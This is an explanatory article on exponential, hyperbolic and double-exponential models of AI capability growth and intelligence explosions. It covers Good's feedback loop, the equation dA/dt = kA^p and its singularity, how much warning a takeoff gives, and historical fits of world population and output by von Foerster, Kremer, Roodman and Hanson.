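# Exponential and hyperbolic growth models of AI capability, and when a hockey-stick curve should be expected

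## What the growth curves look like and why the difference matters

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually extend a curve of AI systems' capability or efficiency into the future. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about which curve to use. Under exponential growth, the measure rises by a constant percentage each year, so every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage also rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the predicted value goes to infinity at a finite date. The model must therefore stop describing reality before that date.

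AI capability might grow faster than its current exponential trend because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an "intelligence explosion", which they define as an AI-driven acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026).

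### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic axes

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. For modest rates, 70 divided by the percentage is a good approximation of the doubling time. Something that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and at 7% it doubles in about ten.

Exponential growth is easier to reason about in doubling times than in growth rates. People tend to underestimate where such growth leads. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described it to one group in growth rates and to another in doubling times. Even in this highly educated sample, the error was much smaller in the group that heard doubling times.

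The table follows four invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | Exponential (doubles every 2 years) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes 80% as long as the last) | S-shaped (ceiling at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 148 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no finite value | 8.7 |

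At year 4 the exponential, the hyperbola and the S-curve all lie between 3.6 and 4.9, and would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. By year 8 the hyperbola is nine times as high as the exponential, and the S-curve is less than half as high as the exponential. The hyperbola's doublings take 2 years, then 1.6, then 1.28 and so on, and their total never exceeds ten years, no matter how many are added.

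S-shaped growth starts out close to exponential and flattens as it nears a limit. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives examples. Cases in an epidemic multiply until few people remain to infect. Airspeed records climbed through several generations of engine, each of which ran into its own limit, and the record now stands at about 3,500 km/h. Since nothing grows forever, an S-curve is the safest long-run description of any trend, but it doesn't help much in predicting when growth will slow. In another of the essay's examples, forecasters of solar power predicted a levelling-off year after year while deployment kept growing at the same rate.

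The choice of axis changes how all these curves look. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 101 to 102. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. An exponential grows by the same ratio in each period, so on a logarithmic axis it becomes a straight line whose slope shows its growth rate. A hyperbola still bends upward. An S-curve begins almost straight and then bends toward the horizontal. Linear growth flattens from the start, because adding 0.5 to 5 is a smaller percentage increase than adding 0.5 to 1.

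*Is my visualization better than yours?* reports an experiment in which people predicting further growth guessed too low from a linear axis and too high from a logarithmic one. They also misread the small tick marks on the logarithmic axis as evenly spaced in value.

### Three sources of a hockey-stick curve

A hockey-stick curve stays nearly flat for a long time and then bends sharply upward. The name describes only the curve's shape, which at least three different things can produce.

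The most innocent explanation for a hockey-stick curve is that it is an ordinary exponential plotted on a linear axis. If the exponential in the table runs to year 20, it reaches 1,024. The first ten years stay within the bottom 3% of the chart, and the curve seems to take off around year 15. If the same exponential runs to year 40, it ends above a million. The curve then seems to take off around year 35, and the first twenty years look flat, including the earlier take-off. The doubling time is the same throughout. The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends, and the bend disappears on a logarithmic axis.

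A hockey stick can also come from a real, one-time change in the growth rate. For example, a new method or a surge of investment can raise growth from one constant rate to a higher one, which appears on a logarithmic axis as two straight segments that meet at an angle. Chan and colleagues cite a possible case in the time horizon tracked by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It doubled roughly every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024, so yearly growth rose from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 16. The steeper segment is still exponential, so it can be extended as a straight line on the logarithmic axis. By mid-2028, that line reaches tasks that take a human expert several months.

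A hyperbola, by contrast, bends on both linear and logarithmic axes. Its growth rate rises throughout, so no single date marks the change. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that some superexponential curves eventually overtake every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

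With only a few data points, a hyperbola and a one-off switch are easy to confuse. The first four doublings of the hyperbola in the table take 2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1 years, and someone could reasonably draw them as a slow exponential followed by a faster one. The two readings give very different forecasts for the next four doublings, which take four years if growth has switched to a doubling time of one year, but less than two and a half years on the hyperbola.

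Forecasters often use AI "takeoff" to mean a real change in the growth rate, whether abrupt or gradual, rather than an effect of plotting on a linear axis. Their definitions otherwise differ, and AI Impacts, a research group, describes two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. His definition doesn't specify the type of curve. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is a dramatic acceleration, but it has intermediate steps that people could observe.

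The textbook chapter *Takeoff* instead classes linear and exponential growth as slow, and superexponential and hyperbolic growth as fast. Hyperbolic growth spread over fifteen years could therefore be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition and a fast one by the textbook's. Checking which quantity a takeoff forecast tracks and how its doubling times change is safer than relying on the labels "slow" and "fast".

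### The feedback loop

The idea that AI could speed up AI research is older than the AI industry. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician Good (1962) imagined people building a machine as intelligent as a gifted human, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

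Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in the form people still quote. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's dates were much too early. He guessed 1978 in a 1962 essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

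The argument describes a loop, but a loop alone doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve. If each machine takes a year to design a successor 10% better than itself, growth is exponential. If better machines also finish their designs proportionally sooner, growth is hyperbolic. If instead the improvements shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, halving each time, capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it more likely that there is none.

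Today the loop runs through the research departments of AI companies, where people decide what to try. They write code, or have AI systems write it, to prepare data, build a model and train it. They run experiments, often on small models, hoping that what helps a small model will also help a large one. They then train the full-size model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

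Experiments and training runs both need computing hardware, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only around a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

AI can speed up some of these ingredients much more than others. It already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but new chips have to be made in a factory. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating while the hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. A company can use an improved AI system to develop the next one almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

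Earlier technologies had such loops too. Faster chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. But human engineers did much of the work, and their number did not grow with each new chip. AI may be able to take over more of the work, and developers may be able to add AI systems more easily than engineers. The essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* notes that money can't make a mathematician's brain run twice as fast, while extra compute can speed up an AI system enormously.

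Chan and colleagues roughly estimate the size of the possible AI workforce. OpenAI has enough compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

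The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's, and it counts only the number of researchers. Twenty million researchers who have to share the same computers for their experiments won't make progress in proportion to their number. The paper lists other frictions. Good ideas get harder to find, researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, training data may run short, some tasks resist automation, and long training runs take calendar time no matter how capable the researchers are. The strength of these frictions determines whether the loop produces a hyperbola, a faster exponential or a short spurt. Any of these could count as an intelligence explosion under the paper's definition if it compressed years of progress into months.

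### Warning time and the size of a lead

Suppose governments begin to act when the measure in the table reaches 16, and AI becomes dangerous at 128. The three doublings in between take six years on the exponential but only two on the hyperbola, where the next three take one. A safety law that needs three years to draft and pass would come into force three years before the danger on the exponential and a year after it on the hyperbola. Waiting for better data before choosing a curve uses up the same time, because the curves look so alike early on.

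Some protective measures suffer more from this than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Defenders have a better chance of keeping pace in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. AI developers also depend on trial and error. When users find a way around a model's safety rules, the company can fix the flaw in the next version. *Takeoff* warns that during very fast growth, a system might become too powerful to modify safely before the fix is ready.

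The curve also determines how far a leader pulls ahead. If two developers follow the same path, with the second always six months behind, the leader's system is always about 19% better on the exponential in the table. On the hyperbola it is 21% better at year 2, twice as good at year 8 and three and a half times as good at year 9. Ord expects such a widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresaw this might be tempted to act first.

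The six-month lag may not hold, though. Most of the leader's spending goes on finding out what works, and Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns this could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A lead in capability would also take time to become a practical advantage. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems far better than any human would have to wait for laboratory experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulatory approval. Both points seem right, and they make a steep curve less dangerous but no less likely.

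The paper judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automated AI research had not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could miss when the curve begins to bend. The paper therefore recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving.

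## The equation that separates exponential from hyperbolic growth

Most mathematical models of a feedback loop like Good's start from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, for example the efficiency of AI software. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly the current level of A affects that speed. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2. In models of automated AI research, p depends on how much extra progress comes from extra research effort.

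### Solving the equation

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. When p = 0, A grows linearly, and when p = 1/2, it grows as the square of time. Ord shows that even at p = 0.999, A grows only as roughly the thousandth power of time, which every exponential eventually overtakes.

When p is exactly 1, the growth rate is k at every level of A, and growth is exponential.

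When p is above 1, it is convenient to write it as 1 + ε. The growth rate is then kA^ε, which rises with A. To see why A reaches infinity, it helps to follow 1/A^ε instead of A itself. This quantity shrinks as A grows, and a line of calculus shows that it shrinks at a constant speed, εk. Anything that falls in a straight line hits zero on a definite date, and 1/A^ε can only be zero if A is infinite. If g is the growth rate at the start, that date is

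t* = 1/(εg)

and the path to it is A(t) = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε), where A₀ is the starting level.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If each doubling on a hyperbola takes 80% as long as the last, ε is about 0.32.

Suppose A initially grows at a rate that would double it once a year, and ε is 0.5. Doubling once a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.69), or about 2.9 years. The table compares this hyperbola with an exponential that starts at the same rate, and with a hyperbola whose ε is only 0.01.

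| Years | Exponential (ε = 0) | Hyperbola (ε = 0.01) | Hyperbola (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 102 |
| 2.8 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 1,142 |

After a year, the steep hyperbola is only 17% above the exponential. After 2.6 years, the hyperbola has grown about 100-fold and the exponential about 6-fold. The hyperbola reaches infinity less than four months later.

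"Doubling once a year at the start" can mean two things, and the choice changes t*. In the table it describes the initial growth rate. Because that rate begins to rise immediately, the first doubling takes only about ten months. If the first doubling instead takes twelve months, t* rises to 3.4 years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through the same ambiguity using Chan and colleagues' values, an ε of 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The singularity comes after 16.7 months if the doubling time describes the initial growth rate, and after 19 months if it is the length of the first doubling.

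### When a hyperbola looks exponential

Halving ε doubles the time to the singularity. At ε = 0.01, with the same starting rate as in the table, the singularity is 144 years away. After ten years, this hyperbola has risen about 1,317-fold and the exponential 1,024-fold. That gap is roughly four months of progress, and the hyperbola's doubling time has fallen only from 12 months to a little over 11. Measurements of technology are rarely precise enough to show such a small change.

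In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) shows the connection by writing p as (n + 1)/n and setting both k and the starting value of A to 1. The solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which reaches infinity at t = n. As n grows, p approaches 1 and the curve approaches the ordinary exponential e^t. The singularity moves later but remains for any finite n.

Li and colleagues measure how hard it is to tell exponential growth from hyperbolic growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, at a constant average rate if growth is exponential and a steadily rising one if it is hyperbolic. An observer records every arrival and knows both the starting rate and how fast the rate would rise if growth were hyperbolic. The observer must decide which kind of growth is occurring, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever it is.

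If ε is 0.39 and each improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine doublings to tell hyperbolic from exponential growth. On the hyperbola, these take 17.3 months on average, which leaves only 1.7 months before the singularity. If each improvement instead raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 improvements but can decide after 6.6 months, with about ten months left, because smaller steps supply more data in the same time.

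The approximation for small ε implies that at ε = 0.01 the observer would need about 88 doublings, a rise by a factor of more than 10^26. The task is harder with real AI progress, because the observer knows neither the starting rate nor ε and doesn't see every improvement.

Values of ε near zero also give forecasts a long tail. To illustrate this, Li and colleagues convert a published 90% range for the returns to AI research into a probability distribution for ε. In this distribution, ε has a 74% chance of being above zero. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because 1/(εg) has no upper limit as ε approaches zero. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how someone can be confident that growth is hyperbolic and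 have very little idea when it will become explosive.

### Between exponential and hyperbolic growth

A power of A is only one possible link between the level of technology and the speed of progress. Ord replaces it with any function at all:

dA/dt = f(A)

Climbing from A to a slightly higher level A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every step from the starting level to infinity gives

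t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must be positive at every level along the way, since progress would otherwise stall. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1.

With other functions, the growth rate can rise forever without producing a singularity. The standard example is f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. Starting from A = 2, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and later on the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so A stays finite at any finite time. On a hyperbola, doubling times shrink by a constant factor each time, so their sum is finite.

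The solution is double-exponential growth, A(t) = A₀^(e^t), in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 3 × 10^16 after four.

Growth only slightly faster than this can reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ord describes a family of functions just below that boundary. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, multiplying again by log(log(log A)) gives a quadruple exponential, and so on. None of these reaches infinity at a finite date, but raising the last factor in any of them to a power above 1 produces a function that does.

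The inventor Ray Kurzweil prefers the double exponential to a hyperbola. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he derives it from a network effect. If each of n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the network's total value is proportional to n log n, and he expects knowledge to build on itself in the same way. In a second derivation, which doesn't involve a network, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power per dollar multiplied by the resources spent on computing, and those resources grow exponentially.

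Kurzweil rejects powers above 1 because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005.

Neither reason settles the matter. The double exponential that starts at 2 passes 10^121 after six units of time, so finite matter and energy would stop it not much later than they would stop a hyperbola. A hyperbola also produces falling doubling times.

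Ord derives A log A differently. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible but admits that it holds only under narrow conditions, which duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily upset. He expects superexponential growth without a singularity mainly because of the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the feedback loop takes. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date.

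*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) analyzes a model in which growing capital pays for more computing power. Depending on the conditions, capability either reaches infinity at a finite date or eventually exceeds every fixed exponential but remains finite at every date.

### The knife-edge argument

Economists call exact exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires p to equal 1. If p could be any number in a continuous range, the chance that it equals 1 is effectively zero.

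Li and colleagues give an example of how exact the balance must be. In their model of automated AI research, a company moves a growing share of its AI workforce from capability research to other work, such as safety. With the values from Chan and colleagues, growth becomes exponential if the diverted share follows one schedule, reaching 47% when A is ten times its starting level and 85% when A is a thousand times that level. If the share rises persistently more slowly, growth is still hyperbolic, and if it rises faster, A eventually grows only as a power of time.

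Ord replies that the argument depends on assuming a power law. If f(A) = kA^p, growth is exponential at p = 1 and hyperbolic at any p above 1, with nothing in between. Someone who doesn't know the form of f should give some probability to functions such as A log A, which produce growth between the two. That intermediate region then looks less negligible, though Ord still considers it small in this setting.

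The knife-edge argument is also about the very long run. If A initially doubles in one year, then over ten years it grows by a factor of 814 at p = 0.99, 1,024 at p = 1 and 1,317 at p = 1.01. A ten-year forecast can therefore treat growth as roughly exponential even if p is slightly above or below 1. A long record of steady exponential growth is good evidence that p was close to 1 during that time, but it can't show that p was exactly 1.

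### Rising growth rates are not enough

Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential, but it isn't hyperbolic, because A is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, 1 divided by the growth rate falls linearly over time. If the growth rate is 10% in the first month and 20% in the second, this value falls from 10 to 5, so it would reach zero in the third month, when the growth rate would be infinite. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months therefore rise far too slowly to be hyperbolic.

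A hyperbola with p = 2 that starts at 10% a month has growth rates of about 11%, 12.5% and 14% in the next three months. Those rates are much lower than Ord's, yet A reaches infinity ten months after the start. If both curves start from the same level with a growth rate of 10%, Ord's has risen 11-fold after six months and the hyperbola only 2.5-fold. The hyperbola doesn't overtake Ord's curve until the last day before its singularity. Ord's curve therefore reaches a given level of capability sooner, unless that level is several hundred times the starting one.

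Even a close fit to a hyperbola would not show whether a singularity will occur, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels reached so far. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, though he counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for one. The percentages also depend on the scale chosen for capability, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing measure grows linearly.

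### What a singularity in a model means

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes A will actually become infinite. Physicists treat many singularities as signs that a model must break down and that something it leaves out must take over. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues read the singularity in their own equation this way. Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the phrase "technological singularity", said in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that he meant a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

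A model that must eventually fail can still be useful, just as an exponential is useful early in an epidemic. Ord argues that a hyperbola could likewise fit a large part of an intelligence explosion before some limit takes over. In the example with ε = 0.5, the model could fail ten days before the singularity and still have correctly described a 10,000-fold rise in A.

### Timing and warning

The formula for t* applies at any point on the curve, so the time left until t* is always 1/(ε × the current growth rate). At ε = 0.5, this is 3.4 times the length of the next doubling, whether that doubling takes a year or a week.

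Li and colleagues add randomness to this rule. With ε = 0.39 and improvements that each double A, the average time left until the singularity is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time. This relative uncertainty stays the same as the singularity approaches, even for someone who knows ε exactly. A government that needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months.

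The essay on hyperbolic takeoff that compared AI systems with a mathematician's brain uses the formula to estimate how long a takeoff might last. It takes ε = 0.5 from a study of long-run growth in world output. It estimates k from rough figures for 2021 and 2022, when companies and investors put about $100 billion into AI and annual revenue from AI software rose by about $10 billion. With time in years and money as a fraction of gross world product (the output of the whole world economy), k comes to about 3, roughly sixty times its value for human civilisation.

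Suppose AI that could replace human effort arrived suddenly, and the world devoted its entire output to improving it. A would start at 1, and the singularity would follow in 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. World output would first double after about 70 days. The essay presents this as moderately strong evidence against a takeoff lasting only about a month.

That conclusion depends on two doubtful inputs. The first is the share of world output that goes into AI. It couldn't be all of it, because the prices of chips and other inputs would soar. The essay's estimate of the limit is closer to 10% to 20%, and starting from 10%, the formula gives about two years instead of eight months. The second input, k, is much less certain. The calculation raises investment to the power 1.5, so if only a tenth of that $100 billion had driven the increase in revenue, k would be about 32 times as high and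 the eight months would shrink to about a week. In the essay's simulations, which vary all the inputs at random, the median takeoff lasts three months, and about a quarter take a month or less.

Other things being equal, a later arrival would also mean a faster takeoff, because a larger world economy could put more resources into AI from the first day.

The essay also considers a transition in which AI gradually takes over the work of improving AI. Growth turns hyperbolic once AI accounts for about two-thirds of the combined exponent on human and AI effort. In most of the essay's simulations, people could see the change coming a year or two ahead, and world output grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. World output was also more likely to complete an eight-year doubling before its first two-year doubling than to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling,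 which is Christiano's test. But there was too little data to estimate how quickly AI would take over the work, so the essay assumes a schedule, and the year or two of warning depends on that assumption as well as on hyperbolic growth.

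## What economic history says about accelerating growth

Researchers have claimed to find hyperbolic growth in only one large data set, world population and output over thousands of years. Both rose very slowly for most of history and then very fast, and their percentage growth rates rose too. If a feedback loop between people and ideas caused this acceleration, AI could conceivably restart the loop, with machines in place of people.

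### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. In the best fit, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. This means the growth exponent p was about 2, and each doubling took half as long as the one before. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was presumably a joke, but the year came from the fit, with a margin of error of about five years.

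The forecast did well for decades. Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that population was still ahead of schedule, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the same for 1994, halfway to the date. Population then dropped below the curve, around 2000 according to *End of the world in 2026?*. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when fewer than 8 billion were alive. When the forecast date passed in November 2026, the population was a little over 8 billion.

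An earlier sign was the peak in the growth rate, at about 2% a year in the 1960s, three decades before the total fell below the curve.

### How people and ideas fed each other

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers an economic explanation for hyperbolic growth. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them, because an invention takes the same work to make however many people benefit. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, and the larger population invents faster.

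In symbols, let N be population and A technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is AN^α, where α is below 1 because each extra person on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is AN^(α−1). If it always returns to subsistence, N must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α = 2/3, doubling A supports eight times as many people. Technology grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person, so population grows at the rate gN/(1−α). Multiplying by N gives

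dN/dt = gN²/(1−α)

This is a hyperbola with p = 2, as in the 1960 fit. Under the less generous assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, p falls to about 1.67, which still produces a singularity.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 population estimates going back to one million BC. On average, the annual growth rate was 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. The last column below applies that ratio to each population.

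| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.57 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.31 |

Population explains 92% of the variation in growth rates in this regression. That figure overstates how well the theory fits, because the regression gives a decade in the twentieth century as much weight as several thousand years of prehistory. Giving longer periods more weight lowers the figure to 62%. When Kremer let the exponent vary, the estimates of p ranged from 1.9 to 2.4.

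Something other than population could have sped up invention, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The probability of the two rankings matching by chance is 1 in 120.

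Five regions that also differed in climate and soil are weak evidence, and the model fits their ranking better than the magnitudes. It reproduces the Old World's population density in 1500 only if population's effect on growth is about six times as strong as in the regressions. Even then, it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

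The simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology instantly, but people can have only so many children. Once technology improves faster than population can follow, income per person rises above subsistence. Kremer assumes that population growth at first increases with income and later declines, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children. Extra output then no longer leads to enough extra people to keep growth accelerating, so hyperbolic growth ends even without a famine or shortage of resources.

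Income has kept growing since 1880, at a fairly steady rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains this with models in which ideas get harder to find. In such models, the population must grow exponentially just to sustain exponential growth, so it is unsurprising that growth hasn't sped up.

If population growth drives the growth of ideas, US income growth should have slowed as population growth fell, unless something else, such as a rising share of people in research, made up the difference. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at around 1.7%.

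### A single hyperbola

Roodman fits one hyperbola to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, random shocks hit growth at every moment and their effects carry forward, so an epidemic that delays an invention also delays whatever people would have built on it. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories, whereas many earlier researchers drew a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error.

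The best fit has ε = 0.55, or p = 1.55. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 10^−69.

The date depends on which data the model is fitted to. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC moves it to 2041, and then using annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade moves it to 2060. Fitting the model to population alone gives 2175. The model fits income per person so badly that the median simulation reaches infinity by 6600 BC.

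Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than even the preferred fit predicts, and since 1960 it has fallen increasingly short of the prediction. The formula t* = 1/(εg) gives a rough idea of the recent shortfall. With ε at 0.55, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires output to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same ε would put the singularity around 2070.

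Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In one variant of the model, production uses up natural resources, and output soars and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

### A sequence of exponentials

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. A new way of producing things starts small, grows at its own constant rate and eventually dominates the economy. The table gives the doubling times from two versions of the model.

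| Growth mode | Simple sum of exponentials | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The preferred version lets each transition be sharp or gradual. The switch to farming, around 4900 BC, is sharp, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The switch to industry is so gradual that the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020. At that point, growth should be about halfway between the two modes' rates, or 5.5% a year. This is closer to the actual growth rate than the hyperbola's 6.5%, but still well above the actual rate.

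Hanson's preferred model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model should fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three.

If the next transition speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thinks such a mode could arrive within a century, though this extrapolates from only three transitions, one of them from growth in animal brains to growth in human populations. A sequence like this could also end in a singularity if new modes kept arriving sooner and growing faster.

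The two readings differ more on how much warning there would be. On Roodman's curve, growth should rise for decades before it becomes explosive, apart from random shocks. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode first makes a noticeable difference in 2041, raising that year's growth rate by about 6% of its previous value. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

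### Whether the data can tell them apart

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, questions whether anyone can choose between these readings with such poor data. The studies also share much of their data. Kremer and Roodman take most of their population figures before 1900 from the same atlas, and Hanson uses an output series that DeLong (1998) built on Kremer's population figures. Similar results from these studies therefore only weakly confirm one another.

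Roodman adopts margins of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Earlier figures can be worse. Hanson relies on an estimate that half a million people were alive some 750,000 years ago, but Roodman checked the source and found that its stated land area and population density imply nearly 10 million.

Garfinkel ran a regression on population up to 1700 and found that ε could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero would mean exponential growth, and 0.5 is about what Roodman finds for population. So the data from before the industrial era fit either an exponential or a hyperbola. Garfinkel wouldn't rely on this result, because the underlying data are so unreliable. He suspects that growth before the industrial era was irregular and that the technology and institutions of the time capped its rate.

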